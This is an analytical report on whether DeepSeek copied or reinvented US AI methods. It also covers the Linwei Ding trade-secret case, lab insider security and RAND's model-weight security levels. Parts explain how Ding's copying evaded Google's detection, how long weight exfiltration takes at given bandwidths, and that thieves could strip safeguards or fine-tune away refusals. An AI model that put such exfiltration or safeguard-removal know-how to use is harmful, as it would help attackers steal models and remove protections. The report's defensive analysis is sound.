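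By DeepSeek's account, no outside model supplied the reasoning examples. R1-Zero generated the first solutions, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. V3 had learned from an early R1-series model. DeepSeek could do this by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base first and then using the resulting model to train the finished V3.

The same paper gives another reason to doubt that R1 was mainly a copy of o1. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on R1's solutions, and even the best of them scored several points below R1 on AIME. R1 scored 79.8 percent, against 79.2 for o1. A model trained only on o1's answers would probably have scored lower than o1, although reinforcement learning afterwards could have closed the gap.

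### What OpenAI had made public about o1

DeepSeek could learn from OpenAI that reasoning models were possible. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. But OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training questions or the scoring rules, and it hid o1's full reasoning traces from customers.

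Competitors learned from these announcements that the approach worked and that long reasoning was worth the extra computation. DeepSeek still had to work out the details, but it had already published the GRPO algorithm and used it to train a mathematics model. Learning from a rival's public announcement is a normal part of research, and it counts as reinvention as long as the lab doesn't use the rival's secrets or outputs.

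DeepSeek's account of its failures fits this explanation. It tried rewarding each step of a solution separately, an approach that OpenAI researchers had described in 2023. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. It also tried a search method inspired by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which failed partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go. A lab that had stolen the method for training o1 would have had less reason to try these approaches, unless it did so before the theft. However, this evidence comes from DeepSeek itself, which could choose what failures to report.

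### Can other researchers repeat it?

Other groups soon tried DeepSeek's recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three follow-up projects from 2025, including one by Hugging Face, a US company that hosts open models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI examples. But he thought attempts to replicate R1 had made it fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance.

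Replications answer one important objection, that DeepSeek's method was too simple to work and must have been a cover story. They can show that the published method works, but they can't establish what DeepSeek did in 2024. Most replications also start from base models trained on web text, which includes answers that ChatGPT users posted.

The earlier papers, R1-Zero's results and the replications make independent reinvention the best explanation for how R1 learned to reason. DeepSeek built on a great deal of US research, including Google's transformer and the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies, but that research was public.

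### The accusations

The first official accusation came within days of R1's release. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, saw "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Sacks did not say what the evidence was. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating. OpenAI said that Chinese companies were constantly trying to distill US models and that it had worked with Microsoft to identify such attempts and close the accounts involved. OpenAI declined to give Nolan any details about DeepSeek.

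Nolan adds that although OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, the visible answers laid out the steps of a solution and might have been enough to help train a rival. A few thousand such answers could have given DeepSeek a useful start, as they do for many labs, but R1-Zero's results suggest that DeepSeek didn't need them.

OpenAI made more specific accusations in a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee on February 12, 2026. According to FDD, OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek employees got around OpenAI's restrictions by routing their requests through other companies, that DeepSeek used unauthorized resellers, and that it had continued to distill OpenAI's models over the previous year. Most of this concerns the period after R1. FDD says in its headline that DeepSeek "stole" OpenAI's intellectual property, but OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained on ChatGPT's outputs, not that it took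 secret files.

FDD also reports that some developers accused DeepSeek of using Google's Gemini models to train an updated version of R1 in mid-2025, so this accusation also concerns a later model.

### The dates in the agencies' advisory

The joint advisory of September 2026 is the most detailed public accusation. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled 12 US models to train "their R1 and V3 models". Most of those 12 did not exist when DeepSeek released the first versions:

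| Release date | US models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| Before V3 (December 2024) | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear from the name | GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano |

OpenAI has never released models called exactly "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". The first may refer to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and the second probably refers to GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. At most three of the 12 models could therefore have helped train the original V3 and R1.

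The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek reused the names. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) records an updated V3 released in March 2025, for example, and DeepSeek released V3.2 at the end of that year. This would explain most of the list, but not how DeepSeek could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. Anthropic released that model in late September, so either the agencies' dates or their list must be wrong.

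The list also omits o1, the model that R1 most resembled and that people most often suspected DeepSeek of copying. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not reasoning models. The agencies say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the specific abilities they list include legal work, creative writing, coaching and agentic tasks, but not the contest mathematics for which R1 became known.

If DeepSeek's campaign began in late 2024, it came too late to affect V3's pretraining data, which ended in July, but it could have affected V3's fine-tuning and the later stages of R1's training. The agencies say "at least late 2024", which allows for an earlier start, but they offer no public evidence of one.

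The advisory is therefore weak evidence about the models that made DeepSeek famous, but better evidence about the company's conduct in 2025, particularly because OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar accusations based on their own records.

### DeepSeek's answer

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the base model had taken in whatever AI-written text was already on the web. The revised paper says that DeepSeek "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the last phase of pretraining.

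These denials are narrow. The statement in the paper concerns pretraining, but a lab distilling a rival's model would mostly use the outputs in fine-tuning. The statement to the reviewers covers fine-tuning but mentions only reasoning examples and only OpenAI. Neither statement rules out that DeepSeek used GPT-4o to write ordinary answers, or used models from Anthropic or Google. The reviewers may have asked only about OpenAI's reasoning models, so the narrow wording isn't necessarily evasive.

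Experts were fairly satisfied with the rebuttal. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, another reviewer, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand".

DeepSeek published the weights, the method and some samples, but not the full training sets. It licenses some data from outside suppliers, according to a company statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. If a supplier used ChatGPT to write its examples, DeepSeek could have trained on a US model's outputs without collecting them itself.

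Outsiders can't settle the matter by looking for ChatGPT's style in DeepSeek's answers. A model might use phrases common in ChatGPT's answers, or even call itself ChatGPT, because its developer distilled ChatGPT or because its training data included many ChatGPT conversations from the web. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing account records that link DeepSeek to large numbers of requests in 2024, and DeepSeek could provide it by letting an independent auditor examine its fine-tuning data.

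DeepSeek probably learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, since it says that web pages in its pretraining data contained answers from those models. Deliberate distillation for the first V3 and R1 is plausible but unproven, and it would more likely have improved the two models' everyday answers than R1's mathematics. For DeepSeek's later models, deliberate distillation is likely.

### Stolen methods or weights?

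Theft of a method is hard to rule out, because a method may be short enough to pass on in a conversation. Someone with access to OpenAI's plans could have told DeepSeek in 2024 that simple rewards for correct answers were enough. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, but no public evidence, known document or former employee connects that intrusion to DeepSeek. The main techniques in V3 and R1 also have published forerunners, so theft isn't needed to explain them. At most, it could have saved DeepSeek some months of experiments.

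Stolen weights are easier to test for, because DeepSeek published its own. A thief can't simply load one model's weights into a network with a different structure. V3 and R1 share an unusual combination of 256 experts per layer and compressed attention, which follows DeepSeek's earlier designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had about two years to compare V3 with their own models, and none of them has announced a match, though they would have had good reason to.

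This makes it very unlikely that V3 or R1 is a disguised copy of a US model. DeepSeek could still have run a stolen model privately and trained V3 on its outputs, which would leave V3's weights looking original. But no public evidence points to stolen weights, and a lab with its own copy of a leading US model would have had little need to buy access through resellers, which OpenAI and the agencies say DeepSeek did.

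## Can research methods be kept secret?

A US lab can probably keep a research method from Chinese competitors for some months, but seldom for years. Its own researchers have to know the method to use it, and once the lab sells a product that depends on it, competitors know that something new works. There may be exceptions, since outsiders wouldn't know about a method that stayed secret.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

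A lab can guard the few large files that hold a model's weights, but it can't monitor what its researchers remember. An engineer who knows that one kind of reward worked and three others failed can take that knowledge to a new job without copying anything.

In August 2022, a Chinese business partner asked Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, whether material on Google's internal network was confidential. According to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. That is an overstatement, because the law can still protect a trade secret that someone carries in memory. But a company can find copied documents far more easily than it can prove that a former employee used a remembered idea.

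Competitors can also infer methods from products, because customers can see how long a model reasons, how much text it can handle and what it costs to run. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed with o1 that longer reasoning improved results.

Knowing that an idea works saves a competitor much of the cost of finding it. If each idea has a 1 in 10 chance of working and costs $50 million to test at full scale, a lab will spend an average of $500 million per success, but a competitor that knows which idea worked can spend $50 million. Real competitors save less, because they usually know only the general direction and still have to try several versions.

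Some know-how, however, is hard to transfer between companies. When Ding was looking for work in China, a recruiter told him that one company doubted whether Google engineers could adapt, because Google had built so much of its own infrastructure. A training method developed for one company's chips and software may fail on another's, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train on Huawei's chips.

### Papers and open weights

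Chinese labs publish enough to learn a great deal from one another, and more secrecy at OpenAI or Anthropic would not prevent that. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, closely followed the design of DeepSeek-V3 but used 384 experts per layer instead of 256.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can see how the model's layers are arranged, but not what data the developer used, how it rewarded the model or which experiments failed. OpenAI exposed some of its design choices this way when it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. Weights can also reveal things the developer did not mean to publish, such as the traces that linked DeepSeek's V4 models to Blackwell chips.

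### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

If Chinese labs depended on know-how that people brought home from the United States, one would expect many of their researchers to have worked or studied there. At DeepSeek, a minority have. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of the 356 authors of DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to V4 in April 2026. They found affiliations for 271:

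| Recorded career | Researchers | Share of the 271 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese institutions | 145 | 53.5% |
| At least one US institution | 80 | 29.5% |
| Abroad, but never in the United States | 46 | 17% |

Many of the US stays were short. Johnston and Zegart's first study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, covered five papers and found that 63 percent of the contributors with US ties had spent only one year in the US.

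The researchers with US experience may matter out of proportion to their number. They are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. But 10 of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers have never had an affiliation outside China, so not all of DeepSeek's core team trained abroad.

Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3 percent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treat this as a US failure to retain talent. The figure is a poor measure of retention because their sample included only people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so it would mostly miss Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or OpenAI. A US university affiliation is also weak evidence that someone knew a US lab's secrets, since universities publish most of their research.

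Research methods can reach Chinese labs more directly through people who leave US labs. Yao Shunyu, for example, went from OpenAI to Tencent. Most of the leading US labs are based in California, which does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A lab there can forbid departing researchers to use its secrets, but it generally can't stop them from working for a rival.

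### What Linwei Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centers. In May 2022 he began copying text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, then converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Over about a year he took 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Wire China reports that prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets among them.

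The secrets concerned the hardware and software used to train models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they described the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate, the system that assigns work to thousands of chips at once, and a custom network card.

Meanwhile, a Beijing startup offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. In November 2023 he pitched it to investors in Beijing, promising on one slide to replicate and upgrade Google's platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

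### How Google found out

Google missed its one chance to catch Ding early. In December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded some files to another personal account. An investigator called Ding, who was in China at the time, and he said he had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google searched Ding's older activity only after this tip, and found the earlier uploads. It locked his laptop and called the FBI, whose agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

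Google's security staff explained at the trial that their software had missed the thefts because Ding's copying and pasting had removed the authors' names and folder locations it used to recognize sensitive documents. Google also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, Ding's 1,255 documents would have made up about one in 1.7 million transfers over the period.

He had also asked an intern to scan his badge at the office while he was in China. Google had an automatic alarm for employees who seemed to be in two places at once, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), yet the company failed to act on the mismatch between the locations of his badge and his laptop.

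### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence for that, and on August 20 he threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). At a hearing in June, he had noted that the uploads ended in the spring of 2023, while the evidence of Ding's plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. His ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

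On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 for its losses (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The maximum sentence was ten years for each theft count. The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage counts, and Ding has appealed the theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

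In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related companies, and the startup program that had invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (Tang, 2026).

### What the case shows about insiders

Ding's method was simple, and it worked for more than a year at a company with far more security staff than most AI startups. Google gave access to these secrets only to employees whose duties required it, but Ding was one of them. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because he first discussed jobs with the Chinese recruiter in 2020 and began taking files in 2022.

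The case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Ding advertised his Google experience on a stage in Beijing. Google might never have noticed a more discreet thief, and someone who memorized a few key results would have left no uploads to find.

Ding's case is also no evidence that stolen secrets improved a Chinese model. Prosecutors did not show that Ding sent the files to anyone, or even that he opened them after uploading them. An expert witness for the defense thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the documents. That witness was working for Ding, but Zhisuan also had few people to attempt it, with two full-time employees and one part-time employee besides its founder. The secrets might have helped a larger company, such as Huawei, connect many weak chips, but they did not explain how to train a better model.

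### How labs have tightened security

Labs have since tried to limit how many people know each secret. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted information about new algorithms and products to small groups, a practice its staff called "tenting". While the company was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office space.

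The reason for doing this is easy to see with made-up numbers. If 500 people know a secret and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

With 50 people, it falls to about 5 percent.

By late 2026 these barriers had become physical. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a second Financial Times investigation, which found turnstiles and "tented spaces" in OpenAI's offices. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

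The labs are also hiring former counterintelligence staff. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. Anthropic says it vets employees strictly, and has told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities.

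Much of this information comes from the companies or from unnamed people familiar with their plans. No outsider has published a test of whether the measures work. Monitoring current employees at least addresses the weakness Ding exploited, which stricter hiring checks would not have done.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, made the best-known case for such measures in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that the labs were treating security as an afterthought while developing the central ideas behind AGI, and that China would obtain those ideas within one or two years unless the labs improved their security.

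He thought that protecting methods was more urgent than protecting weights, because a stolen 2024 model would soon be outdated, while a thief could use the methods to build its successors. He estimated that better methods increased effective compute about threefold, or half an order of magnitude, each year. At that rate, stealing two years of secrets would be worth about as much as having ten times as many chips.

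Aschenbrenner also expected methods to matter more as labs ran out of text to train on. If a lab found a secret way past that limit, competitors using published methods could be stuck however many chips they had. He believed China could eventually build enough chips and power plants to compete, so giving it the methods as well would throw away the US lead. He proposed vetting staff, dividing up knowledge and eventually getting the government's help.

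Events so far support only part of Aschenbrenner's warning. Chinese labs learned to build reasoning models within months, but DeepSeek probably reinvented the methods rather than stealing them. China has also not taken the lead. Its labs had far less compute than US labs in 2026, and stolen methods would not have closed that gap. The warning is stronger as a claim about the future, when a single idea might matter more than it does now.

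### What secrecy costs

Dividing up knowledge among teams slows a lab's own research. Researchers who don't know what another team has tried may repeat its failures, and fewer colleagues can spot a mistake. If this slowed a lab's discovery of new methods by a quarter, the lab would lose a year of progress on methods over four years. Secrecy would have to set its competitors back by at least a year to make up for that.

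Vetting can also drive away a lab's best staff. MacroPolo, a US think tank that has since closed, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. If a lab treats Chinese nationality as a warning sign, some of these people will leave or never apply. Chinese labs would be glad to hire them, and would gain the knowledge the vetting was meant to protect. Checks for suspicious conduct, such as undisclosed jobs or unusual downloads, avoid much of this problem and would have fit Ding's case better.

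### How much time secrecy buys

Even a well-kept secret is valuable only until a competitor finds the method itself. The lag formula from the discussion of chips can give a rough idea of what the delay is worth. That formula assumed that Chinese labs learn every new method at once. If they learn it d years late, the lag becomes

t = (ln(r) + d × ln(g)) / ln(g × k)

As before, r is the US advantage in compute, g is the yearly gain from better methods and k is the yearly growth in each side's compute. With g = 3 and k = 5, a delay of one year adds

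ln(3) / ln(15) ≈ 0.41 years

or about five months. A six-month delay, closer to the time Chinese teams seem to need to reproduce a new approach, adds about two and a half months. The lag grows by less than the delay because the Chinese lab keeps adding chips while it waits. If chip controls kept it from adding any, k would be 1 for that lab and each year of delay would add a full year to the lag. Secrecy is therefore worth more when the chip controls work.

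The formula treats progress as a steady series of small improvements, so it may understate the value of hiding a single very large one. A method is also easier to hide if it never appears in a product. OpenAI could not sell o1 without showing competitors that reasoning worked, but a method that a lab used only to speed up its own research would reveal much less. If labs start keeping their best systems to themselves for a year or more, competitors will have to learn through espionage or their own experiments what they now learn from product launches.

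## Could China steal the weights, and what would it gain?

China's most capable state hackers could probably steal the weights of a leading US model if they made it a priority. Anthropic says it has not secured its weights against such attackers, and that no other frontier developer has either. With the weights, China could run the model in secret and without its safeguards. But it would still need chips to run the model at scale, and it would lack the methods for building the next one. A single theft would therefore advance a Chinese lab by months rather than years.

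### Where developers keep the weights

A developer can't lock its weights in a vault, because the chips need them to produce every token of every answer. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, and the developer stores each one in 4 bits. A byte is 8 bits, so the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one working copy needs at least ten of them. Two servers with eight chips each would hold it and leave room for customers' text. A developer serving customers with 100,000 H200s would run about 6,000 copies at once.

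According to RAND, developers also need the weights for training, research on finished models, their own internal use, and copies that another organization runs in its own data center. Much of this happens on machines that cloud companies own. Anthropic described this as a growing problem in its August 2026 risk report because it keeps adding data centers from providers whose security varies, according to a security blogger's commentary on rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

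Weights are still easier to guard than research methods in one respect. Most employees who work with a model need only its answers, so a developer can give them a program that returns those answers without giving them access to the weights.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024 RAND published a framework for protecting weights, based largely on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing employees, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then described five security levels:

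| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Extra login checks, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few central copies; several people must approve access; monitoring of insiders |
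| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, except to serve customers; supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for China, because eight of the 38 methods are probably available to states but not to criminals. A lab that prepares only for criminals may have no defense against those eight.

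Even a good defense can fail if an attacker keeps trying. If a lab stops 90 percent of a state's attempts, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

RAND therefore recommends several independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing, all four layers of an SL4 system would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But real layers are seldom fully independent. One administrator's account may open several of them, and an attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server may bypass them all.

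### How the protections work

Keeping fewer copies of the weights makes the other protections easier, since a developer can't monitor copies it has lost track of. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have direct access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

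Insider checks deal with people who have legitimate access. They include monitoring, requiring a second person's approval and, at SL4, occasional tests of employees' integrity. They also help against outsiders, because an intruder who has taken over an employee's account looks much like an insider.

Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects them in storage, but a server normally has to decrypt them before running the model. With confidential computing, the weights are decrypted only inside a protected part of the hardware, which receives the key only after proving it is running approved software. An intruder who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for commercial use.

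Developers can also limit how fast data leaves. The example model's 1.4 terabytes are 11.2 trillion bits, so copying them takes:

| Connection speed | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 19 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could finish overnight. Thirteen days would give the security team much more time to notice.

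RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate work. Much depends on what a machine does. Suppose each chip generates 500 tokens a second across all its customers and each token is about four bytes of text. The 16 chips that hold one copy then need to send out only

16 × 500 × 4 × 8 = 256,000 bits a second

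At that speed, copying out the weights would take about 17 months. A server that only answers questions in text could therefore be strictly limited without affecting customers. But the 6,000 copies together would send about 1.6 gigabits a second, so a limit on the company's total traffic would be far too loose to prevent theft. Research clusters also need fast connections, because engineers move whole models between data centers.

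A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the files out, since 1.4 terabytes fit on a portable drive. RAND's higher security levels therefore include guards and a ban on unauthorized devices.

### Where the labs stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with security assessments of the companies (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' defenses, said this was "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor". Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

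Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because RAND could have missed defenses that the company keeps secret or weaknesses that only an insider would know about.

But Anthropic's own risk report supports the main conclusion. Anthropic uses a separate scale of AI Safety Levels, and its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to rud.is, they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. RAND's SL3 covers insiders more broadly, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall slightly short of SL3. The dispute is over whether Anthropic has reached SL3, and nobody involved claims it has reached SL4.

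Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, a list of permitted programs, and hourly login checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. It blacked out caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. The secrecy may be sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

The Financial Times ratings cover only two companies. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate, since labs don't publish their levels.

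Two recent break-ins show weaknesses in the security around model weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at its data suppliers had exploited a flaw to use models they weren't authorized to use, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within hours, and nobody took weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In July, the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Taking over an employee's account is a useful first step toward stealing the weights, but a well-defended lab should have several more barriers in place.

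### What labs have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections for its own models but recommends SL4 for the industry, including protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. Anthropic therefore recommends a level of security that it has not reached itself.

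Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 based its security recommendations on what a model can do. It recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations don't show what security Google has in place, and they depend on Google recognizing a dangerous ability before someone steals the model.

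### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Neither China nor any other state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one leak, or arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a model circulating online was its own and said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

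The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and security officials told RAND that the public never hears about most of the major state operations they know of. China has also targeted technology companies before. In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its network and taken intellectual property.

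The behavior of Chinese labs is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax used fake accounts to distill Claude, which they would have had less reason to do if they had a copy of its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated Chinese models and attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from US models. It also said that American firms were helping to supply training data. Its main findings do not mention stolen weights, though its report has a classified annex. A Chinese intelligence agency could still have a stolen model that it has not shared with commercial labs.

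### What a thief would gain

A thief with suitable chips and knowledge of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) could run the model immediately. RAND says an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. If the thief's chips differed from the developer's, engineers might first have to rewrite some of the software, but that is much less work than training a frontier model.

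The developer could not monitor how the thief used the model or cut off its access. Many safeguards are separate programs that check prompts and answers, so the thief could leave them out. According to rud.is, Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only selected organizations may use, but has broader safeguards. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too. The thief could also fine-tune the model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

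The stolen model would also be excellent for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The thief would have the complete reasoning traces and the probability of every possible next token, which US labs withhold from customers. It could query the model as much as its chips allowed, without triggering the defenses that US labs have built against distillation.

Anthropic expects attackers to want its weights more as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. A lab that can no longer get good outputs through resellers may try to steal the weights instead, although hacking a well-defended company takes very different skills from opening fake accounts.

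Stealing the weights of an unreleased model would give a thief abilities that it couldn't buy or get through distillation, because outsiders can't use the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data.

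A stolen model might also repeat valuable discoveries. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed findings at leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. US authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). A thief who had the model behind such a finding could run it on the same problem.

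Stolen weights, like published ones, would not show how the developer had trained the model. The thief could continue training the stolen model and avoid the cost of pretraining for one generation. But to build a larger successor from scratch, it would need its own methods and far more chips.

### How much a shortage of chips would matter

The effect of a chip shortage depends on what the thief wants to do. The table again assumes that each H200 generates 500 tokens a second, and that an agent working without a break uses 50 tokens a second:

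| Use of the stolen model | H200s needed |
|---|---|
| 100 hacking agents | 16, the number assumed for one copy |
| 325 billion tokens of training data in a month | 250 |
| Chat for 100 million people, at 20,000 tokens a day each | 46,000 |
| 10 million agents working around the clock | 1 million |

By the highest estimate, MiniMax took 325 billion tokens from Claude. Someone who stole Claude's weights could generate that many in a month with 250 chips, a tiny fraction of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies could probably use in early 2026. Chip controls therefore offer almost no protection against a small team that uses stolen weights for hacking or distillation.

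Export controls matter much more if the thief wants to automate a large amount of work. Running ten million agents would take more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Their chips are already in use, so a lab would have to turn off its own models to make room for the stolen one. This estimate is optimistic, since long documents and uneven demand would reduce the output of each chip.

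A Chinese company that offered a stolen model to the public would also risk sanctions and the loss of its foreign customers, because the US developer could compare the model's answers with those of the original. It seems more likely that the government would use the model secretly, or that a company would quietly train its own models on the stolen model's outputs, and both can be done with few chips.

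### Why a stolen model ages

Stolen weights lose value as Chinese labs catch up on their own. If the labs are six months behind, they will have a model about as good as the stolen one in six months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched it in hacking tests, became free to download nearly five months later, on November 4. On the tasks in those tests, someone who stole Mythos 5 on its release day would have been less than five months ahead of anyone who waited for the free download.

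The theft would also leave the causes of the lag in place. US labs would still have several times as much compute and would still be improving their methods. Training on the stolen model's outputs might improve a Chinese lab's next model, but the gap would probably reopen over time.

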